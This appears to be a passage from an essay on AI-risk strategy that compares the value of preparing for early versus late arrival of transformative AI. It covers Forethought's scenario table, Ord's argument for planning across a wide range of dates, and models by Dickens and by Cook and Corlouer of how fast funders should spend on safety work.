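Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that makes the 2027 future worse, but most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 in the table comes from the rows on values and reflection. Without those two rows, 2035 is only 4% better than 2027 for Taylor and 6% better for MacAskill. Some of the worry about power also affects the row on values, because a hundred rulers are less likely than a large democracy to include enough people with good values. But the numbers in these two rows are also the least certain. Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his for reflection. He also gives some weight to a very strict standard for good values, which only people sympathetic to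 utilitarianism would meet. A reader who would be happy with a free and peaceful world has little reason to adopt the 29% or the 54%.

Leverage also depends on how much a given group could reduce takeover risk at each date. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement, which funds much of AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would be doing more by then too, and there would probably be less risk left to remove.

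Taylor and MacAskill draw different conclusions for different kinds of work:

- Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start work on preventing takeover right away should aim at the earlier scenarios. If AI arrives in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and there won't be time to train many more.
- Funders trying to prevent takeover should aim closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well by 2027 would be difficult, whereas a slower takeoff might let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers.
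- People trying to improve the future if there is no takeover should tentatively aim at about 2045, because takeover is probably less likely by then. They would have more knowledge and resources, but perhaps less influence over whoever builds the AI.

Attendees at the 2026 summit showed a similar pattern, since those with later dates were less keen to put more resources into misaligned takeover.

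Taylor and MacAskill changed their minds after seeing the numbers, though not very firmly. They had expected the future to go better if AI came later, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They hadn't fully appreciated how much China's growing influence would matter under their assumptions. They now say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider separating the two factors more important than the results.

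### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that people shouldn't plan for a single date. He pointed out that Kokotajlo's forecast gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be ignoring a 65% chance that it arrives at another time.

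A minister who is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive can't just pick the most convenient plausible date. If geologists say that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the nearby town can't assume that it won't just because that is more likely. Waiting for experts to agree doesn't work either, since they may not agree until AI is already transforming the world, when only the crudest responses would be available.

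Ord wants governments to do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks people already working on AI safety hedge heavily towards it, and may now be betting on it rather than hedging. He admits he can't be sure, because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is doing. If he is right, another early project adds less than it would have when Cotton-Barratt was writing.

The world would also be very different if transformative AI arrived later. Nine years before Ord's essay, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have made voters eager to slow it down. Ord therefore advises people to be more open to policies that seem impossible today and to spend less time following daily AI news. He also wants them to avoid claims that would discredit the field if transformative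 AI is slow to arrive.

The case for planning this way is strongest for work that grows slowly, such as founding an organisation or a new research field. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members.

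A slow project needs only a modest advantage to make up for the chance of finishing too late. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, the slow project has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as a quick one that is sure to finish in time. If the chance is 50%, it has to be worth more than twice as much. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that some slow projects could have 10 or 100 times the impact. However, the projects he cites from his own career are ones that succeeded, and most new organisations never grow that much. In the March essay, he guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI.

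One reader replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. They put the chance of full automation of AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also expect early scenarios to offer more leverage, because the world will have changed less and people can plan more concretely. And they think work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is often not true. That is a good reason to favour work aimed at early arrival when two projects look similar, but even at this reader's odds, a project aimed at late arrival would still be worth choosing if it had ten times the impact.

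Another reader doubts that the field hedges well against AI arriving early. On this view, too many people work on alignment, which may be impossible to finish in time, and too few try to lengthen timelines. People who study the other problems AI might cause tend to assume they have decades, and hardly any of them explain who would solve those problems if AI came in 2028.

Ord recommends that the field hedge while individuals specialise. A researcher who can do something useful this year should carry on, and somebody with a rare chance to rise to a senior government post over ten years shouldn't give it up. Wiblin also reports Ord's warning against choosing whatever would cause the least regret. Someone whose eight-year project becomes obsolete in its seventh year will feel foolish, but the project may still have been the best choice when they started.

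This works only if someone keeps track of what everyone else is doing. Otherwise everyone may specialise in the same date, much as the funders Benson-Tilsen describes all back ten-year projects.

### How fast to spend

Michael Dickens asked how quickly a funder should spend its money when AGI could come at any time. His model assigns some probability to every possible date, rather than dividing the future into a few scenarios, and then calculates which spending plan does best on average.

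In the model, a funder starts with a fixed sum. Once a decade it chooses how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe, and either could be ten times the middle estimate. If AGI arrives before the funder has paid for enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder spends any remaining money on other good things.

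With a median AGI date of about 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of the money a year. If the median is only ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't come. If it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Earlier timelines therefore call for faster spending, but even then not very fast. Dickens says the model isn't correct. For example, it assumes that money turns into research instantly.

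The model's result is stranger when it allocates people's time instead of money. In one example, the field has about 1% of the workers it is likely to need, recruiting and training make it grow by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan in the model is to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. This takes Ord's 2014 advice to an extreme, because the field would do no direct research in the half of possible futures where AGI arrives before 2050. Presumably this plan comes out best because so small a field would probably fail in those futures anyway.

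In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) vary both when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. They assume an S-shaped relationship between preparation and the chance of success, in which small efforts achieve almost nothing, more effort raises the chance steeply, and further effort eventually adds little. The table gives roughly what share of its money a funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030.

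| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Harder safety problems call for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is far away. With little time left, a funder has to reach the level of spending where each extra dollar reduces risk most before AGI arrives. With more time, it does better to let its money grow until it can afford a much larger effort. So if two funders both think AGI is very dangerous, but one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2050, the first should speed up its spending and the second should slow down.

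These percentages are much higher than Dickens's, partly because Cook and Corlouer value only the chance that AGI goes well, not money left over afterwards. An earlier version of Dickens's model did the same and also produced much faster spending. Cook and Corlouer's inputs were also rough. Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about each one, and more than half of the wealth they used to estimate the budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. The contrast between near and distant dates is more believable than any single percentage.

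### When the level of risk changes the plan

Work on AI risk doesn't always do the most good in the most dangerous scenario. A project may make little difference if catastrophe is almost certain, just as it may if catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a project improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 10%, whatever those odds are. It would raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 52.4%, but a 1% chance to only about 1.1% and a 99% chance to only about 99.1%.

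| Risk without the project | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk the project removes | 0.09 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |

The project does the most good when success and failure are equally likely. On the Metaculus curve, where the risk falls from 50% in the late 2020s to 15% after 2060, it would do about twice as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. On Kokotajlo's 2022 estimates, which fall from 90% to 50%, it would do more than two and a half times as much good in the late scenario. On Lifland's estimates for the same periods, 60% and 45%, it would do about as much good in either. The risk is higher for early arrival in all three sets of estimates, but they lead to different conclusions about which scenario to work on. A project may also improve the odds by more in a scenario that fewer people are already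 working on, which could change the conclusion.

The level of risk also matters for people trying to improve the future after AI arrives, because their work counts only if there is no catastrophe. With Kokotajlo's numbers, the chance of avoiding one is 10% in the early scenario and 50% in the late one, so the same improvement is worth five times as much in the late scenario. With a risk of 2% early and 1% late, it is worth almost the same in both.

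If someone thinks AI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, the risk alone gives them no reason to plan for one date over another. The level of risk still affects how much they should spend on AI compared with pandemics or nuclear war, and how much of the AI spending should go to preventing takeover. Other parts of the decision depend only on the date. A student who will finish a doctorate in 2031 can't use the degree to prepare for AI that arrives in 2029, whether the risk is 2% or 80%.
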